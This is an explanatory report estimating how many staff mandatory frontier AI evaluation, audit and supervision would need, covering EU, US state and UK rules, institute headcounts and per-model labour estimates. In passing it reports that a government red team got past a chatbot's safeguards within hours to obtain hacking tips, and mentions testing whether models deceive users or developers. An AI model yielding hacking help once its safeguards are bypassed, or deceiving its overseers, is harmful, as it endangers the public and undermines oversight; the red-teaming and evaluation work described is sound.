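# How many people mandatory AI evaluation, audit and oversight would need

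## What the rules require and which jobs they create

Governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to bring outsiders into the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some test the models, some check whether a company keeps its published safety promises, and some are officials with a standing right to ask questions. The new American state laws use the term "frontier developers" for these companies because they train models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples.

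Outside scrutiny of AI used to rest almost entirely on voluntary agreements. California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers in 2025, Illinois went further in 2026, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These laws create work that requires scarce skills, and published estimates of how many people it would take run from a few dozen to several thousand. The estimates differ mostly because of what each estimator counts. One may count only the people who run tests, while another may count a whole agency, including its lawyers and managers. The number also depends on the rules, which determine who is examined and how often but leave a surprising amount open.

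### Evaluation, audit and supervision

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might spend a morning testing whether a model can break into a mock corporate network, then spend the afternoon reading logs, because a failed attempt can mean either that the model lacks the skill or only that a tool in the test environment crashed.

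In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. Suppose a developer has promised that a named executive will sign a risk assessment before every release. The auditor, who may never use the model, asks for the last three signed assessments, compares their dates with the release dates, and interviews the people who wrote them.

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who may demand information at any time and decide for themselves what to examine. For example, a supervisor who notices something odd in a developer's incident report could send a letter the same day demanding six months of monitoring records.

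Writers don't all use these terms the same way. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" for everything from exploratory evaluation to monitoring. The narrower terms work better for counting staff because the jobs need different people. An auditor of internal controls who can establish that a signature was backdated may be unable to build a cyberattack test, and vice versa.

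### Who does which part of an audit

Stein and colleagues' broad usage has the advantage of letting them break the whole activity into steps. In their scheme, someone develops the audit by deciding what to examine and what would count as a satisfactory answer, someone collects the evidence, and someone judges it. An audit can examine a company's governance (its risk management and lines of responsibility), its security (whether an intruder could steal the model) or the model itself. For the model, they distinguish between benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), adversarial tests (in which people try to make the model misbehave) and studies of its effects on users and society.

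Each of the three steps applies to each of the three objects, which makes nine pieces of work, and a different organisation can do each one. For example, a government institute might design a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a private contractor might run it, and the institute might then decide what the scores mean. A staffing figure that counted only the contractor's people would leave out those who design the test and interpret the scores.

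Stein and colleagues compared how nine auditing regimes in other industries, mostly American, divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. When aircraft are certified, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call criticality: public bodies do more where information is sensitive, companies' claims are expensive to check, risks are uncertain and third parties could be harmed. Advanced AI scores high on all four, so they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those where the tester can see some or all of the model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could do governance audits, security audits and tests that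 use only the model's inputs and outputs.

The paper argues by analogy from nine cases, which show how regulators have divided the work. It does not measure whether the division produced good audits. But the choice between public and private examiners affects any headcount, because overseeing private auditors takes extra staff.

### What the laws require

Of the five laws below, only the Illinois act obliges a developer to hire an outside examiner at a fixed interval.

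| Law | Who comes under examination | How often | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU | At the regulator's discretion | The Commission's AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | August 2026 for enforcement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Every year | An independent third party that the developer hires | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
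| California SB 813 | Only those who volunteer | No set interval | Verification organisations that the state designates | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Annual fee; investigation after a complaint | California's Government Operations Agency | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds as in Illinois | Quarterly risk summaries, no audit | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

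The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day in 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies the annual audit as the most significant difference from the laws in California and New York, neither of which requires one.

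The auditor must check whether the company has a framework, follows it, publishes the reports that the act requires and makes no materially misleading statements about risk. The audit clause does not require the auditor to test a model. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report that accompanies each new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could presumably report little involvement and still comply. The Illinois act therefore creates firm demand for auditors but only indirect demand for evaluators.

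Several details of the act affect how much labour an audit takes. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which slows the work. Her report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, a description of the method, a list of everyone who worked on the audit and a lead auditor's signature. The auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. There is no licence, no minimum team size and no public body that inspects the auditors' work. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

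The act also creates work for the state. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must review incident reports, keep a list of developers and, from 2029, write an annual report. It also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers pay for this work in proportionate shares. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that roughly a year and a half was left to build up auditing expertise when lawmakers passed the bill. By October 2026, less than fifteen months remained.

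California has reversed the order, regulating AI auditors before requiring any audits. SB 813 (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Private bodies therefore largely handle the first of the three steps, developing the audit, while the state judges whether they are competent. The statute does not require any developer to hire a verification organization, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

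From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law without first registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. Both restrictions shrink an already small pool of potential auditors, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the developers. The bill also widens the pool by letting licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

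New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that duty before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is closer to supervision. It gives rulemaking power to a new office, which reports to the superintendent of financial services under the New York State Senate's text. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the office confidential quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. They also file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting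 requirements, so it has some control over how much work its staff will have.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are separate, and the EU has postponed them. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a company. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to source code. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to run and document their own evaluations. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold, so its rules reach more models. But no article fixes how many evaluations the Office must carry out in a year, so it could comply with five technical staff or with two hundred.

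Companies have recently made two commitments that no statute requires. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The work of an evaluator inside a company resembles supervision, but the evaluator lacks an official's legal power to demand anything. If the companies keep these promises, they will be looking for auditors and evaluators before the Illinois duty begins.

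### The proposal for evaluation before release

None of the American state laws requires a government body to test a model before its public release. OpenAI proposed such testing in a blueprint for federal legislation published on 2 June 2026. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan annotated the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation.

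The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. A statute would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer would be "permitted to deploy without penalty".

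Khan objects mainly to this last provision. A developer has to wait only until the evaluation ends or the time limit passes, even if CAISI has not started evaluating by then. The rule is therefore strict when CAISI has enough evaluators for every model in the queue, and it weakens with each model beyond that number. It would fail most often when several developers release models at once, which is also when an outside check would be most useful. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Experts are scarce and companies can outbid the government for them, so she expects the supply of experts to limit CAISI more than computing power does.

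In defence of OpenAI's design, the blueprint would impose the requirement only after CAISI had built up its expertise and capacity, and the time limit would stop an understaffed agency from holding up a product indefinitely. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a single government censor from blocking a release, but she would instead give CAISI a time-limited extension when it runs late, or funding that grows with the number of evaluations. She also mentions Anthropic's rival proposal, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. If a blocking rule also made developers wait for their results, a shortage of evaluators would delay them and give them a strong reason to lobby for more staff. Under OpenAI's rule, a shortage would leave the public without the evaluation but would not harm the companies.

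The blueprint would also have large developers retain an independent auditor every year, and would have CAISI certify private assessors for periodic technical reviews. Khan doubts that the private assessors are needed. She argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently, though she allows for a mix of government and private assessors if the number of models grows.

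### A formula for the number of staff

All these arrangements can go into one sum:

staff = (companies or models covered × reviews a year × person-months per review ÷ working months in a year) + staff who build tests + staff who oversee auditors + support

A person-month is one person working full time for one month. The division converts person-months into full-time equivalents, each of which is the work of one person employed full time for a year. The divisor is less than twelve because people take holidays, fall ill and attend training. Support means lawyers, security officers, computing engineers and managers. The Illinois audits belong in the first term and California's registry in the third. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would need people in all four.

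This example uses invented round numbers. If six companies are each reviewed once a year, each review takes 30 person-months and each reviewer works ten months a year, the first term is 6 × 1 × 30 ÷ 10 = 18 people. Eight people who build tests, four who oversee auditors and six in support bring the total to 36.

If the rule covered models instead of companies, and each company released four a year, the first term would become 24 × 1 × 30 ÷ 10 = 72 and the total 90, with everything else unchanged. Replacing "developer" with "model" in the statute would thus multiply the staff by two and a half. Mutual recognition reduces the staff needed. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if that law, among other conditions, requires equivalent audits, and SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already undergone for similar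 purposes. If one report can satisfy three governments, the calculation should count it once.

Supervision isn't divided into separate reviews, but a year of it can be counted as one review. An official who watches one company full time works ten person-months, or one full-time equivalent. Two embedded evaluators at each of the six companies would add up to twelve full-time equivalents.

The formula gives the average number of people needed over the year, but meeting a deadline requires enough people for the busiest months. In the invented example for models, each evaluation takes 30 person-months, so finishing one in three months would take ten people. About 60 of the 72 reviewers on the payroll are at work at any time, enough to evaluate six models at once, or 24 a year if the models are spread evenly. If ten come due in the same quarter, the reviewers finish six and the other four may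 go on sale without a completed evaluation. Covering all ten would take 100 people at work, or about 120 on the payroll, for the same number of evaluations a year.

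## Staff now in post or budgeted at AI institutes, regulators and evaluators

Britain, the European Union and the United States together employ roughly 150 to 175 people whose main job is to test or supervise the most capable AI models. This total combines three figures of uneven quality. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, quotes a Commission vice-president as saying the AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people. The figure for CAISI, the American centre, is 13 to 33 people, calculated from its budget, and the true number could fall outside that range.

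| Body | Staff | Money per year | Access to models | Date of staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | £66 million | Developers grant it voluntarily | Mid-2026 |
| AI Office | More than 140, of whom more than 40 work in the safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget | The Commission can demand it since August 2026 | Mid-2026 |
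| CAISI | 13 to 33, calculated from its budget | $10 million (about $15 million in fiscal 2026) | Developers grant it voluntarily | November 2026 |

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models before and after their release. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff and three other teams. Perhaps the newspaper counted only technical staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, assumed six to ten technical employees for every support employee, a ratio it described as similar to those at UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. At that ratio, 100 technical staff imply 10 to 17 support staff.

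The institute has £66 million per financial year. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced a further £120 million in October but did not say over what period it would be spent or how many posts it would fund. Spread over three years, the new money would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. The institute spends about £660,000 for each technical employee, including computing, grants and support staff, so £40 million could pay for about 60 more, though most of the money could go on computing instead.

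These staff are evaluators, and their work gives them limited practice in auditing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models, while the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both statements could be true if companies share some things and withhold others, but the kind of auditor Illinois requires would need to see internal documents whether or not the company wanted to share them.

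A British law could require more oversight staff without adding any to UK AISI. In November 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation in *Guardrails for growth*. The committee wants a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a deployment, while UK AISI would supply technical evidence. The regulator would need inspectors and lawyers in addition to the institute's staff, and at least a few technical people of its own to understand the evidence.

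The institute's workload is growing. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and independent model evaluations to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

### CAISI in the United States

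CAISI recently became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The budget documents and pending legislation predate the change and use the old name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, calls the centre "tiny" and gives its allocation as $10 million a year, but does not give a headcount.

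IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes money from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology, lent another $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The lower figure, $10 million, is probably the better guide to what CAISI has now, because fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September and a second report, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), repeated that figure on 30 November.

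IFP's cost model makes it possible to turn these budgets into people. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the parent institute's running costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for other overheads. On top of that larger sum it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The full cost of one employee is therefore

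$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

and $10 million pays for about 22 people, while $15 million pays for about 33.

The British figures can be used to check this method. At the exchange rate that The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million, which would pay for 194 people at $454,000 each. UK AISI has perhaps 110 to 117, if IFP's ratio of technical to support staff is right. The method therefore overestimates the British staff by a factor of about 1.7, presumably because the institute spends more of its money on grants and computing than is assumed here. If CAISI spends its money in the same way, it employs 13 people on the smaller budget and 19 on the larger. But other agencies can lend staff to CAISI at no charge, and those people would not appear in its budget.

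Some of the posts that the money could fund may be empty. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre and repeated changes of director. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Three people would be about a tenth of the staff on the highest estimate and nearly a quarter on the lowest. They might continue the same work there, but a centre this small can lose much of its senior expertise in a single reorganisation.

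Some critics of the move told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office has the most staff of the three bodies, but many of them do no supervision. The European Commission's public description of the Office, *European AI Office*, put the total in spring 2026 at more than 125, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. Of the Office's six units, one handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance. The other four mostly promote AI, and cover robotics, innovation policy, health and the use of AI for social good.

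The later and higher figure of more than 140 comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because it could find and exploit security flaws. Virkkunen replied that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU could therefore have from about 20 to somewhat more than 40 technical evaluators.

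The number of people who supervise developers probably lies between 40 and 140. The larger figure includes officials who neither evaluate models nor open investigations, and the smaller one omits the regulation and compliance unit, whose lawyers would presumably handle much of any case against a developer. The Office can also draw on people it does not employ. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office.

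Besides examining models, the staff write guidelines and codes of practice, develop benchmarks, decide which models carry systemic risk, help national authorities apply the Act consistently and investigate possible infringements. Until August 2026 they depended on developers' cooperation, much as UK AISI still does. UK AISI got better access that way, and when Anthropic announced Mythos, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA.

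### Other countries and private evaluators

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed similar institutes, but doesn't give their staff numbers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries with organisations modelled on the British one, several of which had British help. A country with an institute may still lack a team that can examine a frontier model. For the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the supply of staff in the United States matters most.

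Private evaluators add to the supply of qualified staff. METR measures, among other things, how long a task an AI system can complete without help, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or developers. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models and have no official power to demand it. Their employees are the obvious recruits for an Illinois auditing firm. Governments want the same people, so the total staff of institutes and private evaluators would overstate the number available for a new duty.

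### How many models these staffs test

UK AISI evaluated more than 30 models in the two years from November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is about 15 a year, or 0.15 for each of today's 100 technical staff. At that rate, each model took 6.7 person-years of technical work, or 67 person-months if each person works ten months a year.

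The divisor is too large because the institute began in November 2023 and had to recruit its staff during the same two years. If it averaged 50 technical employees over the period, each model took about 33 person-months. Both results are in the same range as the 30 person-months in the previous section's invented example, but this is partly coincidence, because the calculation counts all the technical staff's work as model testing.

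The AI Security Institute's staff do much besides evaluating models. They research how to keep AI systems under human control, how to align them with their developers' intentions and how society could withstand their misuse. The institute also builds and gives away software for running evaluations, and has more than £15 million to award in grants. Last year it published a study of whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Its publications in spring 2026 included an evaluation of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for hacking ability, as well as a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee and an analysis of how fast cyber capability is growing.

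The analysis of cyber capability also points to the work of building tests, which a count of models leaves out. The institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete in its tests was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, so staff have to keep building harder ones. One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A team may spend months building such a test without evaluating any model, then use it on every model that follows.

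The count of 30 mixes models that developers submitted before release with open models that anyone can download, and it does not separate full examinations from quick checks in one area. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists cyber, chemistry and biology as areas the testing covered. A law might require more, such as checking what the model does inside the developer's own systems. Developers also decide which unreleased models the institute sees and for how long. They might cooperate less under a legal duty, and evaluators would then spend part of their time arguing about access.

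Little is known about how long one evaluation takes, though The New York Times gives two timings. The institute published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but testing may have started before the announcement. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Showing that no comparable weakness remains would take far longer, and red-teamers have no natural point at which to stop looking.

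Quick results can still be valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and companies use the findings to strengthen their systems. The number of models tested per employee doesn't measure what the tests find.

CAISI's output is harder to count. NIST, its parent institute, lists an evaluation of several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test it. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August Congress began to ask why its reports on how safely AI systems were performing had stopped. CAISI may be testing as many models as before and keeping the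 results inside government.

At the British rate of 33 to 67 person-months per model, which is only a rough guide, the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit could evaluate between six and twelve models a year if they were all evaluators and did nothing else. On the same assumption, CAISI's 22 people could evaluate between three and seven. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a busy year could therefore leave several models on sale with no completed evaluation. But the rate comes from a research institute that chooses much of its own work, and a body with a fixed set of tests and no research programme might evaluate many more.

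### Posts and money in the legislation

Governments have published more about budgets than about posts. One clear figure for new posts is the EU AI Office's plan to hire another 53 people, reported in MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. They would help centralise enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. If all 53 were added to the Office's 140 staff, it would grow by 38%, to about 193.

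Those 53 posts can't be used to estimate how many people it takes to evaluate frontier models. Staff who run a sandbox may spend their time helping small companies understand the Act, and staff who enforce the rules on AI products may never test the underlying models. The plan also concerns people the Office wants to hire, whereas Virkkunen's figure counted existing staff.

In the United States, the clearest figure is the president's request of $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. At IFP's cost per employee, the request would pay for 59 people, or about 35 if CAISI spent the same share of its money on things other than staff as UK AISI does. IFP considers the request too low for all the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to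 CAISI, and notes that the administration drew it up before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. The request also covers general monitoring of the field, so only part of the money would go to testing individual models.

Congress still has to appropriate the requested money, and CAISI then has to hire the people. In June 2026 the House science committee separately advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation permits spending but provides no money by itself. Khan's reading of a draft House bill put CAISI's share at about $100 million a year, enough for 130 to 220 people on the same two calculations. CAISI now has perhaps a fifth as many staff as UK AISI, and that funding would give it more than UK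 AISI has today.

In 2022, before Britain had an AI institute, the consultancy Frontier Economics tried to estimate for the British government what AI regulation would cost. The annexes, published as *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), treat the government's own regulatory costs separately from companies' compliance costs. The model describes a very different market from the one the new American laws cover. It starts from 1,506 British AI companies in 2020 and assumes that small, medium and large companies offered two, five and ten types of product each, respectively, or about 4,100 in all.

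A regulator for that market would need many people who could each check a modest product against a list of requirements. Supervising half a dozen frontier developers takes fewer people with rarer skills, so dividing the cost of the older scheme by the number of companies would produce a meaningless figure. Frontier Economics also noted that the corresponding study for the EU AI Act had calculated only the total cost of compliance. Companies bear that cost, and it doesn't show how many officials would be needed to check their compliance.

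Developers pay for the state offices in New York and Illinois, so those offices could in principle grow with their workload, while CAISI depends on Congress for funding. The states' routine work looks small. If six developers qualify, each state will receive 24 quarterly risk summaries a year. At two full weeks per summary, reviewing them would take one official 48 weeks, slightly more than a working year. Incidents are harder to staff for, because one serious report can occupy several people at once and nobody knows how many reports will arrive.

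## Estimates built up from the tasks in one evaluation or audit

The British rate of 33 to 67 person-months per model came from dividing an institute's total working time by the number of models it had tested. A task-based estimate instead lists the jobs in one examination, assigns people and weeks to each, and adds up the time. Few such estimates have been published, and they differ widely. The most detailed one implies 55 to 455 person-months for a single model, while the prices in a more recent proposal imply 9 to 17 person-months for a light audit. These figures describe examinations of very different depth, and current laws do little to specify which kind a developer should undergo.

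### A worksheet for one model

In early 2024 Stein and colleagues collected estimates of the labour needed to audit one model from 11 people at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. For each task, the resulting worksheet gives the staff an audit used at the time and the staff it would need "in 1-3 years" if the risks proved high. Each entry is a number of people and a number of weeks, and the ranges are 80% intervals, which should contain the true value four times in five.

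The figures cover running an audit and judging the results but not building the tests, so they belong in the first term of the staffing formula, not the second. They apply to one foundation model or one "significant update". The worksheet's examples of such updates are GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Claude 2 to Claude 3, both changes of a whole generation. Developers now also release intermediate versions such as GPT-5.5. A regulator that counted each of these as a significant update would multiply its workload, although the labour per audit would stay the same.

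Most of the governance work looks manageable. To examine a developer's quality management system, an auditor checks its documented responsibilities, review and sign-off procedures, complaint handling and user manuals. This took one person two to eight weeks in 2024, and the high-risk column lists one to three people for the same period. Examining the risk management system, which covers how the company ranks and responds to its risks and what happens in an emergency, took one person one to four weeks in 2024, and the high-risk column lists one or two people for the same period.

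Four other rows are on a different scale, at 10 to 100 people each for a month. Stein and colleagues expect certain model and security audits to need more labour than others, with up to a dozen auditors gathering evidence on a single threat. With a dozen auditors per threat, 100 people could work on about eight threats at once.

Counting four weeks as a month, the high-risk column adds up as follows.

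| Part of the worksheet | People | Time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | 1–3 | 2–8 weeks | 0.5–6 |
| Risk management system | 1–2 | 1–4 weeks | 0.25–2 |
| Four largest rows together | 10–100 each | 1 month each | 40–400 |
| All remaining rows | Mostly small teams | Mostly weeks | About 13–49 |
| Total for one model | | | About 55–455 |

The four large rows make up about three quarters of the low total and nearly nine tenths of the high one, so it makes little difference whether a quality management review takes two weeks or eight. Work to improve the estimate should focus on those four rows, starting with why the upper figure is ten times the lower.

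If each person works ten months a year, auditing ten models a year would take 55 to 455 people. But adding up ranges this way exaggerates the spread. The low total is right only if every task in an audit falls at the bottom of its range, and the high total only if every task falls at the top. If the four large tasks varied independently, the chance of all four landing in their lowest tenth would be one in 10,000.

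A rough correction is to assume that each large row follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for quantities that can't be negative and are occasionally very large. If a tenth of the outcomes lie below 10 person-months and a tenth above 100, the median is √(10 × 100), or about 32, and the mean is about 47. If the four rows are independent, their total has a mean of about 190 person-months and an 80% interval of roughly 85 to 320, instead of 40 to 400. Adding 30 person-months for everything else gives about 115 to 350 per model.

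| Models audited per year | Staff, adding the ends of all ranges | Staff, if the large rows vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28–228 | 58–175 |
| 10 | 55–455 | 115–350 |
| 20 | 110–910 | 230–700 |

The rows are probably not independent. A developer that is slow to grant access will slow every test, and a respondent who pictures a very thorough audit will give high figures throughout. The more strongly the rows are correlated, the closer the correct range is to the wider one. The table also assumes that the twentieth audit takes as much work as the first, although auditors who return to the same company already have their access agreements and know where the records are.

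The staffing numbers are annual averages, but if the four large tasks ran at the same time, a single audit would occupy 40 to 400 people for that month, however few audits followed it. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body could keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with agreements already in place, and call on them when work surges. That would reduce the permanent payroll but not the number of qualified people needed.

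Eleven answers are enough to show which tasks informed people expected to take a lot of work, and that they expected some to need whole teams, but too few to narrow a tenfold range. The 11 respondents came from four kinds of employer, an average of fewer than three per kind, and one respondent with an unusually ambitious audit in mind could widen the range in a row of the worksheet. None of them could have had much experience of the high-risk case, because nobody was running such audits in early 2024. Stein and colleagues call their capacity figures "only a first, simplistic estimate". They compared AI with other regulated industries to conclude that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, and used the worksheet to check that conclusion. The worksheet's range of 55 to 455 person-months per model is consistent with it, but is wide enough to be consistent with many other conclusions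 too.

### The time that real evaluations take

The "1-3 years" of the high-risk column run from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2027, so the forecast covers the present. Its condition also seems to be met, at least for hacking, since IFP describes the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. If the respondents were right, examinations of such models should now take dozens or hundreds of person-months.

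This is difficult to check because the staff hours spent on an assessment are much harder to find than its dates. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments of advanced AI up to December 2025 and found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Developers sometimes mention in a system card, the document they publish alongside a model, that outsiders tested the model, without naming them or describing their methods. The contracts are usually confidential.

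The length of an evaluation is a poor substitute for the person-hours it took. UK AISI spent six days on Mythos, and its red team spent six hours attacking a chatbot, but neither figure comes with a team size. If five people worked on the attack, it took 30 person-hours, less than one person's working week. But ten people might have spent a month preparing for it.

The best remaining observed figure is the British annual average of 33 to 67 person-months per model. It only just reaches the bottom of the worksheet's range, even though it includes test-building and research that the worksheet omits. The top of the range is hard to reconcile with what existing institutes do. One of the worksheet's four large rows, at 100 people for a month, would occupy UK AISI's whole technical staff. A complete audit at 455 person-months would take them about four and a half months, yet the institute has been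 testing about 15 models a year.

The respondents may have overestimated, or today's evaluations may be much shallower than the audits they had in mind. Brundage and colleagues' review gives some support to the second explanation. Most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can, although a small number of projects with government institutes went deeper. Assessments were one-off and concentrated on the model, and few examined the company's risk management or safety culture. An evaluator who can't see inside a model or read internal records will finish sooner, so limited access may partly explain the low observed figures.

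### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to describe how deep an audit goes, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her, while at AAL-4 she should be able to detect a company that is trying to deceive her. The authors give rough cost estimates for the levels, "with very high uncertainty".

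| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Who audits | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with some internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
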